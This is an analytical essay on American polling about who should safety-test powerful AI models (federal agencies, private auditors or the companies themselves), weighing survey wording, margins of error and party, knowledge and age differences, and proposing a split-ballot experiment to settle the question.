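Most Americans support safety tests by the federal government, and most also support reviews by private auditors. In two surveys from 2026 that covered both, private auditors got about 8 points more support. The gap may reflect a real preference, but the questions gave the two testers different powers or described them in different words. No published experiment seems to change only the tester.

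### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses could explain why people support outside testing:

- Under the ranking hypothesis, people prefer one kind of outside tester to the other. Support for a government tester and a private auditor should then differ even when both run the same test with the same consequences.
- Under the any-outsider hypothesis, people object only to companies testing themselves. Government testers, private auditors and universities should get about the same support, and self-testing should get much less.
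- Under the blanket-approval hypothesis, people support almost anything that sounds like oversight and pay little attention to who does it. Even a company's own tests should do well if the question presents them as a safeguard.

Each of these may be true of some people, and many headline results fit all three. For example, people with any of these attitudes would say yes to independent safety standards, as 86 percent did in Quinnipiac's poll. RAND's survey fits blanket approval a little better. Most people surveyed by Sargent and colleagues called monitoring important, but "none of the above" was their most common choice of operator.

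*Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes a system of private audits, cites polling as a sign that Americans prefer independent experts to direct government testing. Gallup found 72 percent for independent experts, 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for companies. But those shares overlap, and some respondents may have counted government scientists as independent experts. A better test would compare the same people's answers to separate questions describing a government tester and a private one.

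### Third-party review and the power to block a release

Verasight's June 2026 survey also included questions about three possible regulations. Eighty-nine percent supported making AI companies have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Eighty-one percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk". (A later article by Verasight gives 80 percent for blocking, probably because of rounding.)

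At least 8 percent (89 − 81) therefore supported third-party review and opposed federal blocking. The figure could be as high as 19 percent, the share who opposed blocking. Respondents could not answer "not sure", so some of these people may have had no firm opinion. But the 8-point gap is too large to be chance, because its margin of error is at most about 3 points. Strong support was also lower for blocking than for third-party review in every age group, by 4 to 11 points, so the gap does not come only from lukewarm supporters.

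Private evaluators come out ahead of the government, but this may not support the ranking hypothesis because the two measures assign different jobs. The evaluators would review a system, with no stated power over its release. The government could stop a release, but the question doesn't specify who would run the tests. Someone could trust federal scientists to test a model and still not want politicians to decide whether it goes on sale. The dispute over Anthropic's models had just drawn attention to that worry.

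The wording also favours the evaluators. "Independent" and "third-party" are reassuring words, and the blocking question has no equivalent. "A risk" could also mean a small one. If a pollster swapped the roles and asked about federal review and a private auditor's power to block, the private auditor might well get less support.

Verasight also asked about requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89 percent supported this, the same share as for third-party review. A company could comply by publishing its own tests. If people mainly wanted to stop companies from checking themselves, third-party review should have received more support than disclosure. The equal support is consistent with people approving of any safety requirement, although some may have supported disclosure because it lets outsiders check the company's work.

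### A testing bill and government experts

The gap is wider in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of likely voters. The report lists 71 percent support for "mandatory pre-release safety testing" and 59 percent for "federal national-security testing". So at least 12 percent of voters supported mandatory testing but opposed federal testing or were unsure about it. The margin of error on this gap is probably less than 6 points.

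The label "mandatory pre-release safety testing" doesn't mention a tester, but the question described a bill that would require the companies building the most powerful systems "to conduct safety tests" before release. Taken literally, this wording means that voters gave more support to companies testing their own models under a legal duty than to government experts testing them, which is the opposite of what the any-outsider hypothesis predicts.

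Many voters probably did not read the question that closely. They may have noticed that the bill was strict with AI companies and not thought about who would run the tests. Some may have assumed the government would run them, since the question quoted opponents who said the bill would give the government too much control.

The 71 percent is easier to interpret alongside results for other proposals in the survey. The table gives results from the AI Policy Institute's full questionnaire, in percent. Every question included one argument for the proposal and one against it. The last column leaves out people who were not sure.

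| Proposal | Who would test | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models for national security risks | Government | 59 | 23 | 18 | 72 |
| Models go through a formal safety review before release | Not stated, but the White House would set it up | 65 | 19 | 15 | 77 |
| Congress makes CAISI permanent | CAISI | 64 | 17 | 20 | 79 |
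| Companies must run safety tests before release | Companies | 71 | 13 | 16 | 85 |
| Companies must protect their models from foreign governments | No test | 70 | 14 | 17 | 83 |
| The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies | No test | 69 | 14 | 17 | 83 |

The bottom two proposals involve no testing, but they got almost the same support as the testing bill. This is good evidence that respondents approve of new duties on AI companies in general. Any such duty seems likely to have drawn about 70 percent support in this survey, whoever did the work.

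Blanket approval does not explain everything, though, because voters did not support every restriction equally. The three proposals that would give the government a direct part in testing or review got between 59 and 65 percent, compared with 69 to 71 percent for the other three, so mentioning the government seems to reduce support somewhat. Support was also lower for shared international safety standards (55 percent in favour, 26 percent against). When voters had to choose between safety requirements and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, only 21 percent chose the ban.

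But the order of the questions could also have produced part of this difference. The question about government experts was the first on AI policy. The testing bill came 20 questions later, after voters had read about bioweapons, systems that escape human control and an "off switch" for the most powerful AI. By then they may have been more worried and more willing to support any safeguard.

The two questions also described different kinds of testing. The bill would make testing compulsory, whereas government experts would test models as part of existing work with the companies. The experts would look for national security risks, while the bill covers safety tests more broadly. Critics of government testing warned specifically about "too much influence over private technology companies". Any of these differences could account for several points, so we can't tell from the 12-point gap how much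 the tester matters.

Wording may matter even when the tester stays the same. CAISI got 64 percent, 5 points more than the unnamed "government experts", in a question that described its work on cyberattacks and bioweapons. Voters may have liked the agency's technical-sounding name, or the argument that it would help American leadership. The difference could also be chance in a survey of this size.

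In an earlier poll by the institute, in January 2025, 73 percent of 1,228 respondents supported mandatory safety measures together with approval by a government board before release, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Seven percent preferred no regulation. In June 2026, the institute offered mandatory measures without a board, and 78 percent chose them, while 8 percent chose no regulation. If nothing else had changed in those 17 months, adding a government board would reduce support by only about 5 points. But support for giving CAISI a basis in law was also 8 points higher in June 2026 than support for doing the same for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, had been in January 2025. Opinion, the wording or the samples had evidently changed, so the board's effect could be larger or smaller than 5 points.

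### What happens when the question names the White House

In May 2026, before President Trump signed his executive order on testing, two advocacy-minded organisations polled voters on the idea. One was the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that wants the government to test AI for harm to children and families as well as for security threats. YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for it on 7 May. The institute's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 82 percent of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4 percent opposed it and 14 percent were neutral.

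The same survey also asked about evaluating AI without presenting it as a White House policy. Eighty-eight percent of voters wanted evaluations for national security and 87 percent wanted them for effects on children and families, which is 5 or 6 points higher than support for the White House proposal. Most of the difference seems to come from people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Only 79 percent of them supported the White House proposal, compared with 90 percent of Trump voters, but the two groups were about equally supportive when the question did not mention the White House.

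So people's answers do depend on whom a question names, but probably because of what they think of the president. Someone who dislikes the White House's involvement might still trust a federal laboratory, and the White House would not run the tests itself. The questions that left out the White House also stated what the tests were for, so the name may not account for the whole difference.

The Institute for Family Studies survey did not offer a private auditor as an alternative, so it can't test the ranking hypothesis. It does provide some support for blanket approval, because a strong majority wanted tests for all 11 kinds of harm it listed, from threats to national security to scams and damage to mental health. Few respondents can have had in mind a tester qualified to judge all 11.

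The 82 percent is also 23 points higher than the AI Policy Institute's 59 percent for government experts, although both questions were about government testing before release and the interviews were only five weeks apart. This difference is nearly three times the 8-point gap between third-party review and federal blocking in Verasight's survey. Comparing a government tester in one poll with a private auditor in another is therefore almost worthless, because the difference between the polls could easily exceed the difference between the testers.

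The criticism of government testing in the AI Policy Institute's question may have lowered support, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey, respondents also considered arguments on both sides, including the claim that the private sector can deal with risks faster. Seventy-nine percent then favoured making AI programs pass a government test before use, about the same as the 81 percent in 2024. That survey covered programs that make decisions, and the test would check for bias and breaches of regulations as well as security flaws. People may trust the government more to enforce its own regulations than to judge whether a model could help make a weapon.

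### Federal tests and third-party audits among Republicans

The closest comparison so far comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for it between 8 and 10 May 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4 points. The questionnaire in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) includes one question about federal testing and another about private audits, and both concern national security:

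| Proposal | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government tests advanced AI systems before release | 47 | 30 | 76 | 12 | 11 |
| Companies must undergo independent third-party audits | 50 | 35 | 85 | 7 | 8 |

(The totals come from the number of people who gave each answer, so they can differ by a point from the sum of the rounded shares.)

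At least 8 percent of these voters supported the audits but not federal testing. The margin of error on the gap is about 4.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Question wording and sponsor bias are also weaker explanations than usual. The question about federal testing mentioned that President Trump was considering the plan, which should have raised support among Republicans. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want audits to poll better. In the week it published the poll, it sent the White House a letter recommending mandatory testing and a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department, according to Rocco in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*. The announcement presents both results as support for safeguards and does not mention the gap.

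This is the best evidence for the ranking hypothesis in these polls, but it is not conclusive. The audits were compulsory, whereas the government would only be "allowed" to test. The question described the auditors as "independent" and did not mention who would pay them. It also came later, after respondents had read the statement that Big Tech companies "should not be allowed to police themselves". The gap might shrink or disappear if the two questions differed only in the tester. The poll also covered only Republicans, and other voters might rank the two differently.

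The survey does suggest that a dislike of federal power is not the main reason for the gap. Eighty-one percent said the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. That is slightly more than the share who supported federal testing, even though delaying a release is a greater power. These Republicans may have been reassured that experts would identify the threat. Verasight's respondents could have been reassured too if the question about blocking had mentioned who would find the risk.

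Two further results are weaker evidence for the any-outsider hypothesis than they first appear. Eighty-two percent agreed with the statement about Big Tech policing itself. When respondents had to choose an approach, 71 percent wanted the law to require independent security testing, 17 percent preferred companies to test their own systems voluntarily and 12 percent wanted no testing standards at all. The options did not include a law requiring companies to test their own systems, so the 71 percent may have wanted an independent tester, a legal requirement or both. The AI Policy Institute also found 71 percent support for a bill under which companies would run the tests.

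Approval questions like these also don't show which option people prefer. At least 61 percent of the Republicans (76 + 85 − 100) supported both federal testing and private audits, and at least 70 percent of Verasight's respondents supported both third-party review and federal blocking. These people may still have a strong favourite, as may Gallup's respondents who named several testers.

### Experiments that vary who makes the rules

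An experiment can avoid most of these problems by randomly varying one detail. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to this for AI oversight. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

They ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare two proposals whose features the researchers pick at random. Since the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one changes the chance that people choose a proposal. Here there were three features:

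- The regulation would aim to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

People were 2.9 percentage points less likely to choose a proposed regulation if technology firms developed it. Among the 2,012 Americans, the effect was 2.8 points, with a 95 percent range of about 1.3 to 4.3. Americans were 16.8 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, about six times the effect of who developed it.

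These effects are hard to compare with ordinary polls, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same kind of rule-maker, so the rule-maker could not affect the choice. In the other 57 percent, the effect for Americans must have been about 5 points (2.8/0.57), so the government's proposal won by roughly 52.5 to 47.5 percent. By comparison, voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent.

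One reason for the contrast may be that the AI Policy Institute asked only who should be in charge, while participants in the experiment could also consider what the rules were for. People may have a clear opinion on who should oversee AI when a pollster asks about it directly, but give it little weight when other features of a policy differ too. Careless answers probably also made the effect smaller, because Lundgren and Tallberg included people who failed an attention check in their main results, and random choices pull every effect towards zero.

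The preference for government also varied by subject. It was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 points in warfare, but only 0.6 points in the workplace, which could be due to chance. Tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons have more in common with warfare than with office work, so people might care more about who runs them than the average effect suggests. The differences between countries were larger. Chinese respondents were 10.5 points less likely to choose a proposal by technology firms, while Brazilians were 2.6 points more likely.

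Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Having technology firms develop the rules lowered the average rating by only 0.07 points. Even the less popular options got average ratings above 4, the neutral midpoint. This fits quite well with people approving of all the options while slightly preferring some.

However, the experiment was about who develops rules, and people may apply different standards to testers. It also didn't include private auditors, universities or independent experts, so the modest preference it found for government over companies doesn't help to decide between a government tester and a private auditor.

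Two other possible sources of experimental evidence are also of limited use. The AI Policy Institute mentions split-sample experiments in its 2026 report and attributes the range of support for federal oversight, from 59 to 78 percent, to different framings. But its published results give no smaller sample sizes for these questions, so all 1,007 voters seem to have answered each one. The versions also differ in several ways at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites research from several industries in which audits made a company's claims more credible than the company's own reporting did. This research supports having an outsider, but it compares an audit with no audit, not one kind of outsider with another.

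### A poll that would decide between the hypotheses

A split-ballot experiment with five groups could settle the question. Everyone would read about the same law. Before a company releases one of its most powerful AI models, someone must test whether the model could help a person carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the company can't release the model until it passes. Only the tester would change:

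- the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency
- a private auditing organisation that the developer pays
- a private auditing organisation that the government pays from public funds
- a university research team that the government pays from public funds
- the company that built the model

With these versions, a pollster can change one thing at a time. The federal agency and the publicly funded auditor both depend on public money, so a gap in trust between them would show whether people prefer a public or a private tester. The two auditors differ only in who pays. A gap between the company and the auditor it pays would show how much people value an outside tester that still depends on the company for money.

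No version should include the word "independent", because it may raise support by itself. No version should mention the White House or name the president either. Respondents would say whether they support or oppose the law and how much they would trust the test's result, since people can support a test without believing the tester. Both questions would allow "don't know".

After that, everyone would see all five testers in random order and choose the one they would trust most to run the test. This question needs separate answers for "none of these" and "don't know" to avoid the problem with RAND's "none of the above".

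The test would need fairly large groups. Verasight's survey included a split-ballot experiment on an unrelated proposal to give the public half the stock of AI companies. Support was 64 percent among the 841 people who read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 69 percent among the 849 who read only that "a Senator" had. With groups this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.3 points after allowing for weighting, so the 5-point gap could be due to chance.

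Suppose the true support is 85 percent for one tester and 80 percent for another, and the pollster wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The middle terms measure how much answers vary within each group. The last term is the gap squared, so detecting a gap half as large would require about four times as many people. Detecting a gap of 8 points, such as the one between 89 and 81 percent in Verasight's survey, would require only about 310 people per group.

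This formula assumes a simple random sample, but weighting a survey reduces its precision. The design effect is the factor by which the sample must grow to compensate. With a design effect of 1.5, each group needs about 1,350 people, or 6,750 for all five. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a higher design effect, 1.68, for a survey of 1,330 adults, which would raise the requirement to about 1,520 per group and 7,600 in all. That is a large poll, but YouGov's survey for Anthropic had almost 52,000 respondents.

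Five groups form ten pairs, and with that many comparisons at least one could easily look significant by chance. The pollster should therefore announce in advance that the main comparison is between the federal agency and the publicly funded auditor.

The three hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Support for the law | Choice of one tester |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The federal agency and the publicly funded auditor differ by about 5 points or more | One of the two clearly leads the other |
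| Any outsider | All four outsiders get similar support and the company gets much less | The outsiders share most of the choices and very few people choose the company |
| Blanket approval | All five testers get similar support, including the company | Many people answer "don't know" and the rest are spread across all five |

A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough to support the any-outsider hypothesis, because a small poll can miss a real difference. With 1,350 people per group and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 3.5 points. If the agency and the auditor scored the same, the pollster could rule out a true gap of 5 points, but not one of 2 or 3.

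The results could also be mixed. All five testers might get about 80 percent support, but half the sample might choose the federal agency when they can have only one. That would mean people approve of nearly any test but still rank the testers. A pollster who asked only one of the two questions would learn only one of these things. If the university and the publicly funded auditor did well and the auditor paid by the developer did badly, people would be judging testers more by who pays them than by whether they are public or private.

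Equal support for all five would be the hardest result to interpret. People might be ignoring the details, as under blanket approval, or they might have noticed that a failed test blocks the release and decided that this matters more than who runs the test. To find out, the pollster could tell half of each group that the company may release the model whatever the result. If support fell sharply in that half, people were paying attention to the consequences. Keeping the same precision in each half would require doubling the sample to about 13,500.

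## Break the answers down by party and by knowledge of AI

Democrats and Republicans support a federal AI tester at similar rates, but their trust in the federal government has moved in opposite directions since the presidency changed parties in January 2025. Interpreting the similar support therefore requires knowing whether people had in mind an agency or the president who runs it.

### Party differences in support for a federal tester

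The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey has the most detailed party figures. It covered 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents and others. The table combines these with the breakdown by 2024 vote that the AI Policy Institute (2026) published separately, in percent:

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts should test models | 56 | 65 | 56 | 60 | 61 |
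| Models should go through a formal safety review | 64 | 66 | 65 | 68 | 64 |
| Review should be required, not voluntary | 70 | 62 | 62 | 71 | 59 |
| Government, not companies, should lead on safety standards | 67 | 61 | 57 | 68 | 56 |
| Congress should make CAISI permanent | 67 | 66 | 57 | no figure | no figure |

These groups are small. In a simple random sample of 339 people, the margin of error for a share near one half is 0.98/√339, or 5.3 points. Weighting widened the margin for the whole survey from 3.1 to 4.2 points, a factor of about 1.36. If it had the same effect among Republicans, their margin is:

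5.3 × 1.36 ≈ 7.2 points

A February poll by AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, had a similar margin of error, 6.4 points, for its 378 Republican respondents.

The margin of error on a gap between Democrats and Republicans is even wider, at about 10 points. Every party gap in the table could therefore be due to chance, including the Republicans' 9-point lead on testing by government experts. But the survey is also too small to establish that the partisan differences are "negligible", as the AI Policy Institute calls them. On CAISI, the real gap could be anything from a 9-point Republican lead to an 11-point Democratic lead.

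The last two columns give another reason for caution. Republicans were 9 points more supportive than Democrats of testing by government experts, but Trump voters were only 1 point more supportive than Harris voters. On required review and government-led standards, the gap is larger by vote than by party. Harris voters were 12 points more supportive of both than Trump voters, which is slightly more than chance would normally produce.

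The parties were also close in Verasight's larger survey, where 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes. The figure for all adults was 49 percent, so independents must have been less supportive. If they made up 30 to 40 percent of the sample, about 41 to 44 percent of them chose the government.

Among Democrats, 91 percent supported third-party review and 83 percent supported letting the government block a risky model. Among Republicans, the figures were 87 and 80 percent. Third-party review therefore led by 8 points among Democrats and 7 points among Republicans. If distrust of President Trump explained that lead, the lead should have been much larger among Democrats.

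The parties seem to differ more on whom they trust to judge the disputed Anthropic model. Among Republicans, 38 percent trusted the government and 9 percent trusted Anthropic. Verasight writes that Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, but gives no figures for Democrats or independents. Overall, 30 percent trusted the government and 14 percent trusted Anthropic. If Republicans were 30 to 45 percent of the sample, then as a rough estimate, 23 to 27 percent of everyone else trusted the government and 16 to 18 percent trusted Anthropic. That would put the government ahead by less than two to one, compared with about four to one among Republicans.

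This contrast makes sense, because only the trust question was about the Trump administration's own fight with Anthropic.

### How trust in federal agencies changed with the presidency

AP-NORC and USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, asked 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 how much they trusted information about the government from various sources. They recruited the respondents from a panel that NORC selects at random. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) gives these shares for people with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies, in percent:

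| Party | September 2020 (Trump) | July–August 2024 (Biden) | July–August 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56 | 72 | 41 |
| Independents | 35 | 37 | 41 |
| Republicans | 48 | 26 | 49 |

The changes between 2024 and 2026 are far too large to be chance, since the 2026 margins of error are 6.0 points for Democrats and 6.4 for Republicans. *State of the Facts 2026* describes these shares in its main findings as "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, although they also include moderate trust. AP-NORC (2026) describes them correctly in its press release. The difference matters because strong trust among Republicans barely changed, from 8 to 9 percent, so almost all of their increase was in moderate trust. Among Democrats, strong trust fell from 30 to 12 percent.

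The president's party can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats trusted agencies' information more than Republicans did in 2020, when Trump was also president. The deeper fall this time may have more to do with what happened to the agencies. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026) point out in *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* that thousands of federal employees have left or lost their jobs since Trump returned. They also found that the parties agreed on one subject, with about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike having little or no trust in federal information on vaccines.

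Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has changed in a similar way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence, in percent:

| Institution and job | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 54 | 74 | 70 | 61 |
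| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59 | 65 | 60 | 53 |

(Pew counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.)

Among all adults, doubt about the government rose only from 62 to 67 percent, so the total doesn't show most of the change within parties. In 2024 more Democrats doubted the companies than the government, but by February 2026 more doubted the government. The two were rated on different jobs, so this doesn't directly compare them as testers. Still, when a 2026 rating puts companies above the federal government, some of their lead may come from Democrats who would have ranked the government higher two years earlier.

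### Why support can be even when trust is not

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows that Democrats can disapprove of the president and still support a government AI tester. Among Democrats, 94 percent disapproved of how Trump was doing his job and 67 percent wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, so at least 61 percent (94 + 67 − 100) held both views. By the same calculation, at least half disapproved of Trump and supported testing by government experts.

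Many people do seem to separate an agency's staff from the president. In AP-NORC's survey with USAFacts, 55 percent thought the president's political beliefs had a lot of influence on federal information, but only 26 percent thought the same of agency employees' beliefs. Few people want the president to be in charge of AI, either. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee it, 11 percent chose the president, 24 percent Congress, 26 percent state governments and 28 percent the tech industry. (The industry came first only because the poll divided the government into three.)

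*Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president. Only 40 percent of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent were not sure. Among Democrats, 4 percent approved of each.

The wording of the CAISI question probably helped make support similar across the parties. Voters read that a future administration could weaken CAISI, and that supporters thought a law would ensure consistent testing "regardless of who is in office". Democrats could support the law to protect CAISI from Trump, and Republicans to protect it from his successor. Supporting the law for either reason doesn't require trusting the tests that CAISI runs today.

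Like several earlier surveys, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026 found that people can want the government involved in AI while disapproving of its record. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet about eight in ten, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. At least about 47 percent must therefore have held both opinions. Few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

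A less reassuring explanation is that two partisan differences happen to cancel out, leaving support about equal in both parties. Democrats may be more willing to regulate companies, as the 12-point gaps between Harris and Trump voters suggest, while Republicans currently have more confidence in the government that would regulate them.

### What a new president might change

No published poll seems to give party figures for the same question about a federal AI tester under both a Democratic and a Republican president, so what follows is inference.

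If the two tendencies are cancelling out, a Democratic president would end the balance, because Democrats would be both more willing to regulate and more confident in the regulator. If Pew's changes since 2024 reversed and support for CAISI moved half as far as confidence did, Democratic support would rise by 10 points to 77 percent and Republican support would fall by 4 or 5 points to about 61 or 62 percent. The gap between the parties would grow from 1 point to about 15, while overall public support would hardly change. The assumption that support would move half as far is a guess, and the effect could be much smaller if people think mainly of the agency's staff.

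Trust might change little under another president from the same party, unless the new administration treated the agencies differently. In AP-NORC's table, Democrats' trust was 15 points lower in the second of two surveys taken under Trump.

Naming a politician can apparently lower support among people in the other party. In Verasight's split-ballot experiment on the proposal to give the public half the stock of AI companies, 59 percent of Republicans supported it when the sponsor was "a Senator" and 48 percent when the sponsor was Bernie Sanders. With perhaps 300 Republicans in each half, the margin of error on that 11-point drop would be more than 9 points, so the evidence is fairly weak. A similar experiment could tell half of a sample that CAISI runs the tests and the other half that "the Trump administration" runs them. A large gap among Democrats would suggest that their support for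 a federal tester depends on not being reminded of the president.

Trust in private auditors might swing less, since elections don't change who runs them. If so, the gap in trust between government testers and private auditors could widen among supporters of the party out of power and narrow among supporters of the party in power. A poll taken under one president would then poorly predict how the public will rank the two under the next.

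### Measured knowledge and claimed expertise

The Future of Life Institute's survey tested what its 2,000 respondents knew about AI. They judged whether AI could already do each of 16 things, such as recommending films, translating accurately or deceiving people. Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, then divided them into three groups and reported whom each group most wanted to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI:

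| Correct answers | Share of sample (approximate number) | Top two choices for expert-level AI | Top two choices for superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 | 24% (480) | International scientific organisations; independent scientific organisations | The same |
| 8–11 | 61% (1,220) | International scientific organisations; national regulators | National regulators; international scientific organisations |
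| 0–7 | 15% (300) | Technology companies; international scientific organisations | Technology companies; national regulators |

People who scored highest preferred scientists to both companies and regulators, and people who scored lowest put the companies first. But Bryson Gillette published only each group's ranking, not the percentages. The lowest group had about 300 people, so the margin of error on each percentage is nearly 6 points even before weighting, and the companies' lead in that group may be small or due to chance.

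Besides knowledge, the test measures whether respondents believe AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Just under half answered the deception question correctly, and fewer answered the shutdown question correctly. Someone who believes AI can do these things scores higher and also has more reason to want outsiders in charge, so the same belief could produce both the high score and the preference for scientists.

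Claimed expertise goes with nearly the opposite attitude. People who called themselves advanced or expert, used AI often or worked in the tech industry tended to agree with the low scorers. They supported regulation but were more open to a role for the companies. Bryson Gillette's figures for support for unrestricted development show the resemblance:

| Group | Support for unrestricted development |
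|---|---|
| People who work in AI or machine learning | 52% |
| People who claim advanced or expert knowledge | 46% |
| Tech workers | 39% |
| Daily AI users | 39% |
| People with low test scores | 39% |

Frequent use of AI does not seem to be a good sign of knowledge in this survey, because the high and middle scorers used AI about as often as adults overall. Some people who claim expertise may overestimate it. Others may be experts who trust the industry more because they have jobs, investments or colleagues in it.

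A pollster who asks people how much they know about AI can therefore find that "informed" Americans are relatively friendly to the companies, while one who tests their knowledge can find the reverse. Gallup's trend in the share of adults who consider themselves knowledgeable relies on self-assessment. JUST Capital's result for daily users is also weak evidence of what better-informed people think.

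### Age

Age may explain part of the difference in knowledge. Among the low scorers, 36 percent were under 35, while 47 percent of the high scorers were 55 or over. The high scorers were also much more likely to have a college degree. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68 percent of college graduates preferred government-led standards, compared with 58 percent of other voters. Bryson Gillette did not publish results that hold age and education constant, so its published results don't show whether knowledge itself makes a difference.

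It isn't clear that young people are friendlier to the companies. The table compares answers, in percent, to the AI Policy Institute's question about safety standards and Verasight's question about the final say. The last column leaves out people who were not sure.

| Survey and age | Government | Companies | Not sure | Government's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 18–34 | 49 | 35 | 16 | 58 |
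| AI Policy Institute, 35–49 | 62 | 22 | 16 | 74 |
| AI Policy Institute, 50–64 | 54 | 32 | 13 | 63 |
| AI Policy Institute, 65 and over | 75 | 15 | 10 | 83 |
| Verasight, 18–29 | 58 | 19 | 22 | 75 |
| Verasight, 30–49 | 45 | 17 | 38 | 73 |
| Verasight, 50–64 | 44 | 14 | 42 | 76 |
| Verasight, 65 and over | 52 | 12 | 35 | 81 |

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the oldest voters were 26 points more likely than the youngest to choose the government. The margin of error on that gap is about 12 points (215 people in the youngest group and 306 in the oldest), so the gap is too large to be chance. In Verasight's survey, adults under 30 chose the government more often than any other age group, mainly because fewer of them were unsure. Verasight's trust question shows no clear pattern by age. In every group, between 27 and 34 percent chose the government and between 11 and 18 percent chose Anthropic.

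One of the two surveys covered likely voters and the other covered all adults. Verasight removed respondents who failed its attention checks, while the AI Policy Institute kept them and gave their answers less weight. Random answers move the results of a two-way question closer to an even split, so if more young people answered carelessly, the institute's youngest group would seem more favourable to the companies than it is.

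AP-NORC's October results are another reason to doubt that group, because they show more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those 60 or over. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite, with 41 percent of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those 65 or over. AP-NORC draws its panel at random, so its result is probably the better guide to young adults in general, though its poll measured concern about AI and not trust in the people who test it.
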